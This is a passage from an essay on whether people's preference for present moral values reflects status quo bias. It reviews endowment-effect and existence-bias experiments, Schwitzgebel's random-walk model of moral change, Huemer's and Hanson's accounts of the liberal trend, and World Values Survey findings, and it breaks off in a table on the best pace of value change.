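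Another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe suggests that people do not necessarily think more highly of something because they own it. Half of a class of 63 students received pens, and the rest received a token for an unspecified gift. When everyone could choose between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56% of those who already had pens chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others. Yet when the students rated how attractive various gifts were, those who had pens did not rate pens higher than the others did, so they seem to have disliked giving the pen up.

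Bostrom and Ord concede that such attachment may be neither irrational nor inappropriate. People who swap mugs reluctantly may not be judging that one option is better than the other. Similarly, a man might be sad to think of his values dying out while admitting that the values people hold in 2400 will be just as good. The mug experiments help explain his sadness, but they do not show that he is wrong about anything.

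The economists Hartman, Doane and Woo surveyed two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including the service they already had, and understood that their answers would help to set company policy. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% ranked their own service first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's service at a 30% lower price. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% ranked their own service first, and only 5.8% preferred the reliable service at a 30% higher price.

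The two groups of customers differed little in income or electricity use. But Kahneman and colleagues admit that the customers with frequent power cuts may have learned to cope with them, or even come to enjoy dinner by candlelight. The same doubt would arise if we could survey people today and people in 2400 and found that each group preferred its own values. Both groups might be biased, or each might have values that suit the life it is used to. The laboratory studies avoid this problem because the experimenters assigned each person's starting option at random, and nobody could adapt in a few minutes.

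### Thinking things good because they exist

The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall studied evaluations more directly. *Status Quo Institution Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a summary of four experiments on this theme. According to the post, people rated an existing state more highly than an alternative, and found a shape more attractive the more common they thought it was. Imagining an event also made people think it was more likely, and they therefore judged it to be better.

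This last finding suggests that such a bias may not always favour present values. If people became convinced that their descendants would inevitably care much more about animals, the same bias might lead them to approve. They would then be favouring the values of 2400 with as little justification as others have for favouring present values.

Age has a similar effect. The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* describes five experiments by Eidelman, Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall. People rated a university's degree rule more highly the longer they believed it had been in force. They also thought better of acupuncture when they believed it was older, which is reasonable if useless treatments tend to disappear. But they also found a painting more pleasing and an oak tree more beautiful when they thought it was older. In the last experiment, they rated a piece of chocolate more highly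 if they believed the brand had been on sale for 73 years instead of 3. When asked for their reasons, they mentioned things like taste, texture and smell, and nobody mentioned the age of the brand.

A person who defends present values might likewise say that they are kind or fair, unaware that she also favours them because they are old. But if age has this effect, the bias should favour old values over recent ones, as the argument from survival does.

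According to *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), Crandall and colleagues also found that people accepted torture more readily when the researchers described it as an existing practice instead of a new one. Torture is closer to the dispute over values than chocolate is, and the principle of conserving valuable things does not justify the greater acceptance, since torture has no value worth conserving. Participants may have assumed, however, that an existing practice had proved effective or passed some legal review. People can also accept torture as a means of getting information without coming to care less about its victims. The experiment shows that calling a practice "existing" can affect how readily people accept it, but not that it changes their values.

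Other research suggests that the tendency varies from person to person. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) argues that it depends on how much a person resists change. In a reanalysis of earlier data, Americans who identified more strongly as Republicans were the ones who favoured a long-standing practice. In *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, Blanchar and Eidelman (2021) found that people who were more prone to equate age with goodness also tended to see social inequality as legitimate. A third factor, such as a conservative upbringing, might produce both attitudes. If people differ this much, an average result does little to explain why any particular person wants to preserve present values.

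Judgements also depend on what a person regards as already existing. Smiley and Fisher (2022) told people about an unfamiliar technology and varied the date given for its invention. People rated it more favourably if they believed it was invented before they were born. In three further studies, people's age when a real technology appeared strongly predicted what they thought of it. If values work in the same way, people in 2400 will see whatever they grew up with as normal, including changes that would appal us.

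### Higher standards for change

People may also demand more justification for a change even when they don't think the existing option is better. *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (2024) reports three experiments. In the first, 137 students read about a rule on how many hours of courses students must take in their main subject. Some read that the rule was 32 hours and might change to 38, and others read the reverse. The change would not affect current students. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the justification needed for a rule at 6.36 when it was the proposed change and 5.34 when it was already in force. A third group judged the two rules for a new programme that had no rule yet, and gave an average of 5.56. The researchers infer that people increase the justification they require for a change more than they reduce it for an existing rule.

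On average, these students treated the two rules as about equally good but still demanded more reasons for switching. That could be sensible, since there is little point in replacing a rule with one that is no better. People can ask for a good argument before a change without claiming that every change would make things worse.

In the third experiment, 130 students read that their city allowed or banned advertising billboards, and then looked at evidence from a supposed investigation. When the evidence was evenly balanced, they thought it justified the existing law better than the alternative, whether the existing law allowed billboards or banned them. When the evidence favoured the existing law, they recognised this. But when equally strong evidence favoured the alternative, they thought it justified both laws about equally.

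This is harder to excuse than asking for a reason. If people weighed moral arguments in the same way, a good argument for giving animals more weight would look inconclusive where the average was 0.3 but decisive where it was already 0.4. Guided change would still happen, but more slowly than the evidence warranted. However, the students were volunteers on one American campus, and probably few of them cared much about billboards. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the stronger a person's preference between options, the less it mattered which one already existed. Many people have strong views about honesty or cruelty, so the effect may be smaller for those values.

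Status quo bias has appeared in very different kinds of choices, including those about investments and billboards, and people do not notice it in themselves. This makes a similar bias about values more likely but does not establish one. However, people who judge the future by their own values will prefer those values even without any bias.

### How people think about changes in values

The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published *The End of History Illusion* in 2013. In six studies, they asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed over the past ten years or how much they expected to change over the next ten. The questions covered personality, tastes and values such as success and security. At every age, people looking back reported more change than people looking ahead predicted. When 30-year-olds predict less change than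 40-year-olds remember, one of the groups seems to be mistaken.

People might have misremembered how much they had changed. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues could compare people's answers with a survey that had tested the same adults twice, about a decade apart, which suggested that the error was in the predictions, but for values they relied on what people remembered.

The method can also make people seem to underestimate how much they will change, even when their predictions and later reports are both sound. Suppose a man expects the weight he gives to strangers to rise or fall by 0.1 over the next ten years, but has no idea which. If someone asks him to predict that weight, his best guess is his present one, so he seems to expect no change. Ten years later he will know which way it moved and will report a change of 0.1. Asking people how much they expect to change, without asking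 for the direction, would avoid this problem.

Even if the illusion is real, someone who expects her values to change little may not object to their changing. The result may still explain why the values of 2400 seem so foreign, since people who think their own values have finished developing may find it hard to imagine reasonable people coming to hold different ones.

In *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton described six studies in which people tended to expect that others would come to share their views on politics, science and entertainment. They expected more agreement in the future than they thought already existed, and the tendency was strongest when they regarded their views as objectively correct. Rogers and colleagues also ran a field experiment on political donations with more than 660,000 people, which indicated that such expectations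 can affect behaviour.

This fits the earlier argument that someone whose values differ from the average should want the average to move towards her. Many people evidently look forward to a society that has changed in their direction, and are not defending the status quo. But Rogers and colleagues measured what people expected, which can differ from what they want. They also asked about many opinions that are not values. Two people who disagree about a president, for example, may have the same values and different beliefs about what he will do.

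People who expect the future to agree with them can be relaxed about change in general but dismayed by a description of particular descendants who disagree. Their unease about the year 2400 would then depend on what they picture. Researchers who asked only whether people welcome "changing values" would miss this, because each person could have a different change in mind.

In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert combined their own studies with decades of opinion polls. They found that people in at least 60 countries believe that morality is declining, and that people have believed this for at least 70 years. But when pollsters asked people in different years about the morality of their contemporaries, the answers stayed much the same. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that the decline is an illusion. They explain the illusion by arguing that people hear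 mostly about bad behaviour in the present, while their memories of past bad behaviour become less upsetting.

The steady ratings are not quite conclusive, because people might keep rating their neighbours the same if standards of decent behaviour fell along with behaviour itself. This is less of a worry for concrete questions, such as whether people had treated the respondent with respect the day before, than for questions about general moral standards. The study also provides little evidence about values in the strict sense, because people can behave worse while caring about the same things, for example when they are poorer or more frightened.

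Belief in decline can make people wary of further change, because they infer that change is usually for the worse. If the belief is an illusion, a person who opposes change for this reason is mistaken about history, and better information could correct the mistake without changing what she values.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also found that the impression of decline weakened, disappeared or reversed when they asked about people who had lived before the respondent was born. Smiley and Fisher found that people's judgements of a technology depended on whether it appeared before or after their birth. Both results suggest that people use the world they grew up in as a reference point, though neither shows that people think the best values in history fall within their own lifetimes. A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old who both want to keep "the values we have" may therefore mean the values of periods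 sixty years apart.

### Improvement and deterioration

In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), the philosopher Kevin Tobia tested whether people treat moral improvement and moral deterioration alike. He used a story based on Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848 and reportedly had a different character afterwards. In one version a kind man becomes cruel, and in the other a cruel man becomes kind. Although the two changes are the same size, people were more inclined to say that the man had remained the same person when he improved.

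If people think about societies in the same way, they may see kinder descendants as a continuation of themselves and crueller ones as strangers who have replaced them. Their apparent wish to prevent change would then be a wish to prevent deterioration. This would help explain why people who are glad slavery ended can still be uneasy about the values of 2400, which they have no way to judge.

Tobia's story concerns only one man, and the phrase "the same person" is ambiguous. A wife who says that her husband is not the same man since the accident does not mean that he no longer exists. Participants may have meant only that the man's character had changed, though this would not explain why they treated two equally large changes differently. Nearly everyone also agrees that kindness is better than cruelty, so the story does not test how people react when they do not know whether a change is an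 improvement. A preference for existing values would have most influence in those cases.

Paul Bain and colleagues came closest to asking about whole societies. For *Collective Futures* (2013), they ran eight small studies with a total of 595 participants. Participants imagined the year 2050 after a change such as action on climate change, looser abortion laws, legal marijuana or more power for a particular religious group. They then rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, technology, and people's character and values. The researchers compared these ratings with how much participants supported the change now.

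Only ratings of how warm and moral people would be were associated with present support in every case. Participants who imagined a kinder society were more likely to favour the change that led to it. Their expectations about crime, technology and what people would value in 2050 predicted their support less consistently.

Participants who foresaw a warmer society than today's tended to support the change, which counts somewhat against the idea that people simply want the future to resemble the present. But the direction of cause is uncertain, since someone who already favours legal marijuana may for that reason imagine friendly people in 2050. The participants also rated warmth and morality by their own standards. If a society came to regard strict honour as the highest form of decency, a participant today might rate it as cold even though its members thought it more moral than ours.

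### Exchanging the labels on two sets of values

A direct test would apply Samuelson and Zeckhauser's method to values. The experimenters would write profiles of two societies, A and B. People in A might give somewhat more weight to family loyalty and somewhat less to strangers than people in B do, and the two societies might also differ in their attitudes to animals, honour and comfort. A random half of the participants would read that A describes people today and B describes people in the future. The other half would read the same profiles with the labels swapped. All participants would then say which society is better.

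A participant may choose the profile closer to her own values, which would not in itself show bias. But because participants are assigned at random, the two halves should have similar values. If the labels had no effect and 55% of one half chose A when it was labelled "present", about 55% of the other half should choose A when it was labelled "future". A large difference between the halves would therefore have to come from the labels. The experiment can thus detect a bias that the reversal test cannot detect when people judge changes to their own values.

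Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula suggests that, if the two profiles were equally popular without labels, about 58.5% of participants would choose A when it was labelled the present and 41.5% when it was labelled the future, a gap of 17 percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, 130 people in each half would give a good chance of detecting such a gap. If the effect were half as large for values, the experimenters would need about 540 in each half.

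None of the experiments described above did this with values. The closest are those in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, where the researchers exchanged the labels on degree rules, election candidates and billboard laws. A less well-known study may have tried it with values, but none of the studies usually cited as evidence for status quo bias did.

The hardest part would be making the labels believable. People know roughly what their own society cares about, and would not accept a profile that ranked honour above everything as a description of the present. The experimenters could keep the differences small enough that most readers would not know which profile was accurate, and tell them the truth afterwards. A preference for the present is also most suspicious when the differences are small. But *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* suggests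 that people favour an existing option more when the alternatives are unlike it, so a test with very similar profiles might find little effect. Large differences would be believable in a story about an invented country, although participants would then be judging a status quo that was not their own.

The word "future" also has its own associations. Someone who believes in moral decline may rate a society lower because it comes later, and someone who expects progress may rate it higher. To separate these beliefs about the direction of history from a preference for whatever exists, the experimenters could give a third group the labels "past" and "present". If participants favoured the present over both the past and the future, neither a belief in progress nor a belief in decline would explain the result.

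Participants should also describe their own values before they see any profile. Otherwise, a person who reads that people today care a lot about loyalty might decide that she must too, and the label would have changed the standard she judged by.

The experiment would need to ask both whether society *should change* from A to B and which society is better. The first question might make participants think of the disruption. The second avoids this, but it could miss people who rate the two societies equally and still want a stronger reason to accept the change, as the students did with the degree rules.

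If the labels did make a difference, Nebel could still reply that Cohen's conservatism about value made the preference rational. The experimenters could test this by including some features that hardly anyone thinks valuable, such as indifference to prisoners' suffering. If participants rated even that indifference more leniently when it was labelled "present", Cohen's principle would not explain their answers.

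## What the history of moral change shows about drift and direction

Most people today approve of the largest moral changes since 1700. They are glad that slavery is illegal, that women can vote and that crowds no longer gather to watch executions. Their approval does little to show that values tend to improve, so it gives us little reason to trust the people of 2400. Anyone who holds present values will approve of the changes that led to them, whatever those changes were. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, has an imaginary sceptic call this close to a truth by definition. Someone raised to admire Spartan warriors or the plantations of Virginia would have thought that our culture had gone wrong.

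People's approval of past moral changes is weak evidence of progress, because they would be almost as likely to approve if values had drifted at random as if values had improved.

### Whether anything could count as evidence

In *Value evolution*, a post on LessWrong, Phil Goetz argued that there can be no evidence that morality has improved, because evidence has to be something that could have turned out differently. He asked readers to describe a history that would lead a whole society to believe, for a hundred years, that the values of earlier centuries were better than its own, and still not adopt them. He thought this was impossible, because a society that judged other values superior would already hold them.

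One commenter replied that the same argument would rule out evidence that knowledge has improved. People cannot keep believing that their ancestors' opinions about physics were truer than their own, because they would adopt the older opinions. Yet few would conclude from this that we might know no more physics than people did in 1700. The commenter also described a history of the kind Goetz asked for. If archaeologists discovered that a very advanced civilisation had existed 8,000 years ago, but could not recover its theories, we would believe that it knew more than we do without being able to adopt its beliefs. Archaeologists might also discover that some distant ancestors had lived in circumstances like ours and had been much kinder, happier and more prosperous. People who believe in objective moral truths could then reasonably suspect that those ancestors had better values, even if nobody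 could tell what those values were.

This shows that Goetz's argument proves too much, but the comparison with physics is only partly reassuring. A person who rejects modern physics can still see that it predicts eclipses, whereas kindness and happiness are signs of good values only to people who already care about them. A Spartan archaeologist might have looked at the same remains and concluded that these people were soft.

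Another commenter mentioned the admirers of Sparta. For more than two thousand years, people elsewhere have wished they valued courage and discipline as much as the Spartans did, but nobody can acquire such values just by deciding to. A society of these admirers could go on thinking that an earlier people had better values. Like the man who wishes he cared more about strangers, they show that people can judge other values to be better without holding them. The ancient Greek and Hindu stories of a world in decline are less useful as counterexamples because they mostly describe people who fail to live up to a standard that the storytellers still accepted.

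A more promising reply was that people can judge *how* values change without judging where they end up. A commenter gave the example of diet. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to eat more fish will already be doing so, but he can also want to eat whatever good nutritional studies turn out to support. Similarly, people can prefer guided change to random change before they know where it will lead. Historians can investigate whether people changed their minds because they had learned something.

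Goetz doubted that they had. He thought people adopted new values when doing so benefited those in power, and that the northern United States opposed slavery because its short growing season made slaves a poor investment. Commenters pointed out that most of the tropical colonies in the Americas had ended slavery before the United States did in 1865, and that northern factories could have used slaves all year. They also noted that Quakers and evangelicals had led the large campaigns against slavery in the English-speaking world. Goetz answered that he had never meant his theory to hold in every case. Economic interest probably did matter a great deal, but it is a poor guide to who gave up slavery first.

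### A random walk seen from its end

In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky quotes a character from one of his dialogues, who points out that if people measure progress only by how similar a society is to their own, a random walk will look like inevitable progress.

Schwitzgebel's model shows how strong the illusion can be. It has 26 parameters, each running from −1 to +1. A society at +0.8 on racial equality treats it as a great good, while one at −0.3 thinks people ought to favour their own race. Suppose each parameter rises or falls by 0.1 every generation on the toss of a coin. After *n* generations, the typical distance between the old and new values is 0.1 × √(26*n*), as long as no parameter reaches the end of its scale. For ten generations, or about three centuries, that comes to 1.6.

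The formula is the same for the past and the future, so values ten generations ago and ten generations ahead are both about 1.6 away from today's. The table shows typical distances from the values of someone alive today and from those of someone who lived ten generations ago.

| Generations from today | −10 | −5 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from today's values | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
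| Distance from the values of ten generations ago | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

To someone alive today, history looks like a fairly steady improvement up to the present, and the future looks like a decline. Ten generations ago, a single generation's changes had about an 80% chance of bringing society closer to today's values, and five generations ago the chance was about 90%. Someone who lived ten generations ago would see the same history as a decline from the start, with today as one stage of it.

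The reversal test treats this pattern as suspicious, but a person alive today has made no mistake in reasoning, because she is right about the distances by her own standard. She would be mistaken to treat the apparent moral progress as a discovery about history, since she would have seen progress wherever values had drifted. She also can't extrapolate the trend, because the distance from present values has been shrinking for centuries but can't fall below zero.

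### How to tell an arc from a random walk

Schwitzgebel proposes a test that does not depend on anyone's approval. According to what he calls the Arc of History Theory, values slowly and imperfectly tend towards the best ones. If the best setting for some parameter is +0.8, societies already near +0.8 should mostly stay there, and any that stray should return. A society at −0.6 should move towards +0.8 with some setbacks, perhaps through −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. According to the Random Walk Theory, no setting is hard to leave, and trends are temporary and run in different directions in different cultures.

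To tell direction from drift in moral change, researchers would have to survey many cultures over centuries or millennia, looking for values that societies keep once they adopt them and for a direction of change that cultures share. Schwitzgebel asks, for example, whether societies that come to value democracy go on valuing it, and whether rules about sexual purity have relaxed everywhere or just loosen and tighten over time. People with very different values, such as a Spartan and a modern Dane, could carry out this survey together and agree on the result.

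One simple way to distinguish drift from direction would be to measure how fast a society's distance from its starting values grows. Doubling the time doubles the distance if values move steadily in one direction, but multiplies the typical distance by only about 1.4 if they wander at random. With steps of 0.1 on every parameter, a society would be 5.1 from its starting point after ten generations if the steps always went the same way, compared with 1.6 if they were random.

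Researchers could still mistake random drift for direction. Schwitzgebel allows that a random trend within one culture might have enough inertia to last for decades or centuries, so a long trend in one country proves little. Random steps would also tend to carry extreme societies back towards the middle of the scale, because a society at +0.9, for example, has more room to fall than to rise.

A more basic limitation is that an arc may not be moral. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that history might bend towards whatever suits capitalism. Societies would then move in a shared direction and stay where they arrived, as the arc theory predicts, without their values improving. People can use the test to distinguish direction from drift, but they need another reason to call the direction an improvement.

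### The liberal trend

The philosopher Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* makes the best-known case that moral change has a direction, toward liberal values. He uses the term for a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Adultery was once punishable by death and is now a ground for divorce. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves, but every country has now outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and roughly half were by about 2011.

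Huemer gives three reasons for thinking that moral change has not been a random walk. The changes concern many issues but all fit one coherent outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society.

He lists nine issues, including war, torture, women's suffrage and colonisation. If a separate coin toss decided the direction of each, the chance of all nine going the same way would be 1 in 256. But the issues are linked. Racism helped to sustain slavery, and the end of the colonial empires spread the ideal of self-government. If the nine trends amount to three independent ones, the chance is 1 in 4. The world's nearly 200 countries are not independent observations either, because they copy, conquer and pressure one another. Values that spread from a few powerful countries would look like a worldwide trend even if those countries had arrived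 at them by chance.

Some of the trend may also reflect changes in practices more than in values. Better policing can reduce murder among people who value life no more than before. One commenter on *Value evolution* imagined bringing a Roman to the present, and thought he would be more surprised that we manage without slaves and gladiators than horrified by their absence. On this view, people in the past often accepted cruelty as a means to order or prosperity. Others doubted this. Many people today want criminals to suffer as an end in itself, and a Roman might be appalled by our society just as they would be appalled by a future that treated offenders with affection, even if crime fell.

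Even so, a trend that has lasted for centuries on so many issues fits the arc theory better than it fits the simplest random walk. There is also some evidence that certain values last once they are widely adopted. Revolutionary France ended slavery in its colonies in the 1790s, Napoleon restored it, and France abolished it again in 1848. No country has since made slavery legal again and kept it so. Countries seem to abandon democracy more easily. Huemer thought it was poised to spread worldwide, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress describes illiberal populism as destabilising democracy across the world.

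### Explanations of the trend

Huemer explains the trend with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In his account, a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors. They persuade others, partly because they reason better and partly because many of them are writers or leaders, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted his position, it was easier for others to extend that tolerance to atheists.

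This describes how guided change could happen without anyone seeing far ahead. But influential people can also spread values that merely suit them, and it would take detailed historical evidence to show that the better reasoners usually won.

The economist Robin Hanson gives a different explanation in *Testing Moral Progress*. National values vary along two main factors, and one of them rises closely with national wealth. An unusual jump in wealth comes with an unusual jump in that factor. Hanson thinks that wealth causes most of these changes in values. Huemer objected that rich aristocrats in the past were not at all liberal, but Hanson notes that a society's wealth can have effects that a person's wealth does not. For example, families in rich countries have far fewer children than families in poor ones, even where rich and poor families in the same country have about the same number.

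If Hanson is right, moral change has had a consistent direction, but this may be because people became richer rather than because they understood morality better. That would not make liberal values bad. The security that comes with wealth might free people to consider strangers they had been too frightened to care about, or it might just make them comfortable. But the explanation does imply that the trend could stop or reverse if people became poorer.

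Hanson also argues that rational learning would not produce a steady trend. If a woman could foresee that the evidence of the next 50 years would convince her that prisons are too harsh, she should already believe it. A perfect learner's opinions therefore change unpredictably, like a random walk. Huemer can reply that people are imperfect learners who find it hard to accept ideas far from those of their culture, so they approach the truth slowly and predictably. But Hanson's point complicates Schwitzgebel's test, because very good learning would also lack a steady direction, although its steps, unlike those of aimless drift, would become smaller as people had less left to learn.

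We can also make sense of moral progress without moral realism. The book *Moral Teleology* argues that cultural evolution can explain how morally welcome changes arise and accumulate, and that realism cannot.

### What four decades of surveys add

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Some researchers using it have reported a worldwide rise in individualism, and others found that values favouring personal freedom were spreading, though faster in liberal democracies than elsewhere. These findings support Huemer's claim about direction better than his claim that societies are converging.

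Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) examined the answers of about 406,000 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in every wave up to 2022. Differences between countries had grown on 27 of the questions, and most on those about tolerance and obedience. Countries' average views on whether homosexuality is justifiable were 141% more spread out at the end than at the start. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest results, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

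Much of the divergence came from rich Western countries moving towards tolerance while average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Wealth alone does not explain this. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Neighbouring countries also became more alike in their views.

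Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction and still grew further apart, so divergence does not rule out a shared long-term direction. Suppose two countries start at 0 on a scale of moral values and both move toward 0.8, one covering 30% of the remaining distance each decade and the other 10%. The gap between them widens for five decades, reaching about 0.35, then narrows, falling below 0.1 after twenty decades. Data from the first four decades would show only the widening.

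Pakistan is harder to reconcile with a shared arc, because it moved the opposite way on obedience. Independent random walks would explain why most countries drifted apart, but not why neighbours became more alike or why the divergence was strongest on questions about personal freedom. The results best fit a third possibility, that regions follow their own arcs. Forty years is less than two generations, so none of this settles what happens over centuries. Many of the questions also mix values with factual beliefs. For example, people may disagree about divorce because they disagree about what it does to children.

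### Better in some ways and worse in others

The researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks that some values have progressed and others have drifted. The clearest progress, in his view, is that people who used to be treated badly are now treated better. He believes that almost everyone in history would have agreed that a slave would be better off free if society lost nothing by freeing him. Most defenders of slavery claimed either that some people were better off as slaves or that others gained enough from slavery to justify it. This kind of progress counts as progress by past standards as well as ours, at least where the defenders had their facts wrong.

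Other changes would have horrified our ancestors, and Armstrong does not think that better information would have changed their minds. They might ask why people hardly know their second cousins and gossip about celebrities instead of neighbours. They might grant that courts are fairer than duels and still despise us for letting officials defend our honour. Societies also strike different balances between honesty and tact, or pride and humility, and Armstrong sees no reason to think that the balance is improving rather than just shifting. We have declined in these respects by the standards of the past, and we should expect our descendants to decline by our standards.

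One objection is that support for slavery rested partly on values, not only on mistakes about facts. In the American South, some people who owned no slaves valued white supremacy for its own sake, and one secessionist declared that Mississippi would rather see all its white people die than accept equality. Someone with those values would have counted abolition as a decline, so the line between the two groups of values depends partly on whose standards one uses. On the other hand, some of the supposed decline may be a change in means rather than ends. Strong family loyalty encourages nepotism, so people may have given up some of that loyalty to get fairer institutions.

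Armstrong's suggestion is still better than having to describe all moral change as either one arc or one random walk, because Schwitzgebel's test can give different answers for different parameters. Suppose six of the 26 parameters rise steadily by 0.05 per generation while the other twenty wander in random steps of 0.1. After ten generations, the society's values are about 1.9 from where they started, and the wandering accounts for more than half of the squared distance. Someone who grew up with the final values may approve of all 26 changes, although only six had a direction, so she would do better to ask about each change separately.

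The writer Holden Karnofsky urged readers to make ethical decisions that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress, and some objected that future generations would merely have different opinions. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replies that by moral progress he means changes the reader would count as improvements, for example because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, and not just any changes that happen to occur. He does not think morality is objective, but he cares what he would conclude after learning and reflecting more. He compares this with taste in art, which he considers subjective even though people can sensibly try to improve theirs.

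This is close to using reflective values as the standard, but it doesn't show how much past change was progress. Karnofsky expects most readers to see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as an improvement, and says his advice is not for those who see it as a random change. Most will agree with him, but people whose values had changed at random would be just as sure that their changes were improvements. A stronger reason to call this change progress is that many people came to accept homosexuality after getting to know gay people and finding that what they had heard about them was false.

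If values have drifted at random, ours are no more likely than those of 1700 to be close to people's reflective values, but people still have reason to resist further drift. If values have followed an arc of improvement, ours are probably better than those of 1700, and people have reason to let change continue. Someone who thinks that change has improved values until today but will spoil them from now on has to explain what is different about the future. The explanation might be a new technology or the end of economic growth, but it can't be found in the record of moral change.

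### Values that could have turned out otherwise

If values have changed at random, they could easily have ended up elsewhere, and even change in a consistent direction may depend on accidents. In a LessWrong post, Gordon Worley took this as a reason not to mind when values change. His main example was effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources and who worry about losing their commitment as they get older. Worley would let them lose it, because they hold their values as a result of conditions in their lives, and those conditions change. He added that most of us would be troubled to see racists arranging incentives to keep one another racist despite contrary evidence. He suspected that people who oppose changes in values do so out of attachment to the present and fear of impermanence rather than on principle.

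A commenter replied that every value has causes, so having causes doesn't show which values are worth keeping. To reach his conclusion, Worley also needs the premise that a value is not worth keeping if events could have produced a different one. But that premise is itself a judgement about what matters. Worley gives people who reject it no reason to let their values go, and applying it consistently would leave no values to keep. The commenter compared people who are content with their values to the winner of a race, who does not agonise over the other runners who might have won.

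Worley answered that he was not telling anyone what to do. But he also wrote that he would not consider any value worth preserving against drift, and that it seemed odd to keep anything except what is useful in one's circumstances. Things are useful only for some purpose, however, and people's purposes come from their values. His example of the racists has a similar weakness. They seem wrong to resist change because they are ignoring evidence, so the example supports guided change rather than drift. As another commenter put it, changing one's mind after hearing a new argument differs from having a cosmic ray alter one's brain.

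The contingency of values is therefore a weak objection to simply wanting to keep them, just as the accidental origin of driving on the left gives nobody a reason to switch. It is a stronger objection to the belief that present values are better than others by a standard independent of them. If a coin toss had decided whether a woman came to think that comfort matters more than honour, her thinking so would be no evidence that it does.

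Huemer answers this worry with an analogy to the age of the Earth. Most people who believe that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old do so because experts in their culture say so, and in most earlier cultures trusting the experts would have led them to a false answer. They still know how old the Earth is, because their own experts used a reliable method. A belief about slavery can likewise come from a person's upbringing and still be knowledge, provided that her society reached it by a process that tends to correct errors. If a survey like Schwitzgebel's showed that values had only drifted, she could still prefer present values to those of 1700, but she could no longer cite their history as a sign that they were closer to her reflective values.

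## The dispute over how much the values of human and AI descendants should change

Moral values have changed a great deal, whether or not the changes have had a direction. Anyone who wants the people of 2400 to share today's values is hoping for something quite unlike the last four centuries. They would have to interrupt a process as old as recorded history, even though they may think of themselves as defending the status quo.

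### Two things people might mean by "the status quo"

Suppose the average weight people give to animals has long risen by 0.02 per generation and is now 0.3. One person wants it to stay at 0.3, and another wants it to keep rising at the same rate. After ten generations, the average would be 0.3 if the first person got their wish and 0.5 if the second did. Yet both can honestly say they want things to stay as they are. The first wants to preserve the values people hold now, and the second wants to preserve the process by which values have always changed, which would end if values were held fixed.

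In Bostrom and Ord's water story, intelligence changed only when the poison arrived or left. Values change without such a disturbance, so people who want to preserve them have to act in every generation. This weakens the common argument that people should preserve values because they should not meddle with what they do not understand, since fixing a large society's values for centuries would also be very ambitious meddling. Cohen's conservatism can also support the process by which values change, because many people treasure the old practice of arguing about right and wrong and raising children who argue back.

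But people can also have an unjustified preference for the process of value change. Values have always changed, but that gives nobody a reason to welcome the next change, just as the long history of plague gave nobody a reason to welcome the next outbreak. Yet some people answer every worry about the values of 2400 by saying that values have always changed.

### Faster, slower or the same

Bostrom and Ord applied their test to how much influence parents have over their children's traits, without asking which traits the parents would choose. One can similarly ask whether values should change from one generation to the next more than they do now, less, or exactly as much.

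Asking how fast values should change avoids the difficulty of changing the standard of judgement itself. The pace is an ordinary parameter, like a speed limit, because a person can keep one standard throughout, such as her reflective values, and ask which pace would serve it best.

When the reversal test is applied to the pace of change in values, a reformer who wants faster change and a traditionalist who wants slower change both pass. Someone who wants change to stop altogether also passes, because he would welcome every reduction in the pace until it reached zero. He may still be wrong, but he has nothing to explain here, although he had a great deal to explain when the question was whether each present value is exactly right.

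Many people are probably content with the pace at which values change today, but they need to explain why that pace is best. A mother might be equally dismayed if her children agreed with her about everything or about nothing, and feel that the present amount of disagreement is healthy. She can say that a society which never changes cannot correct its mistakes, and that one which changes too fast loses things it should have kept. That is a good reason to think the best pace lies somewhere in between, but it does not show that today's pace is the best one.

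She would need to know how far a society is from its reflective values and how long its guided and random steps are. Let *d* be that distance, and let *m* and *r* be the lengths of today's guided and random steps. If changing the pace multiplies both lengths by *s*, the society's average squared distance from its reflective values at the end of the next generation is (d − sm)² + s²r², which is smallest when s = md/(m² + r²). The table gives the squared distance for *d* = 1 and *m* = 0.1.

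| Pace | Weak drift (*r* = 0.2) | Moderate drift (*r* = 0.3) | Strong drift (*r* = 0.5) |
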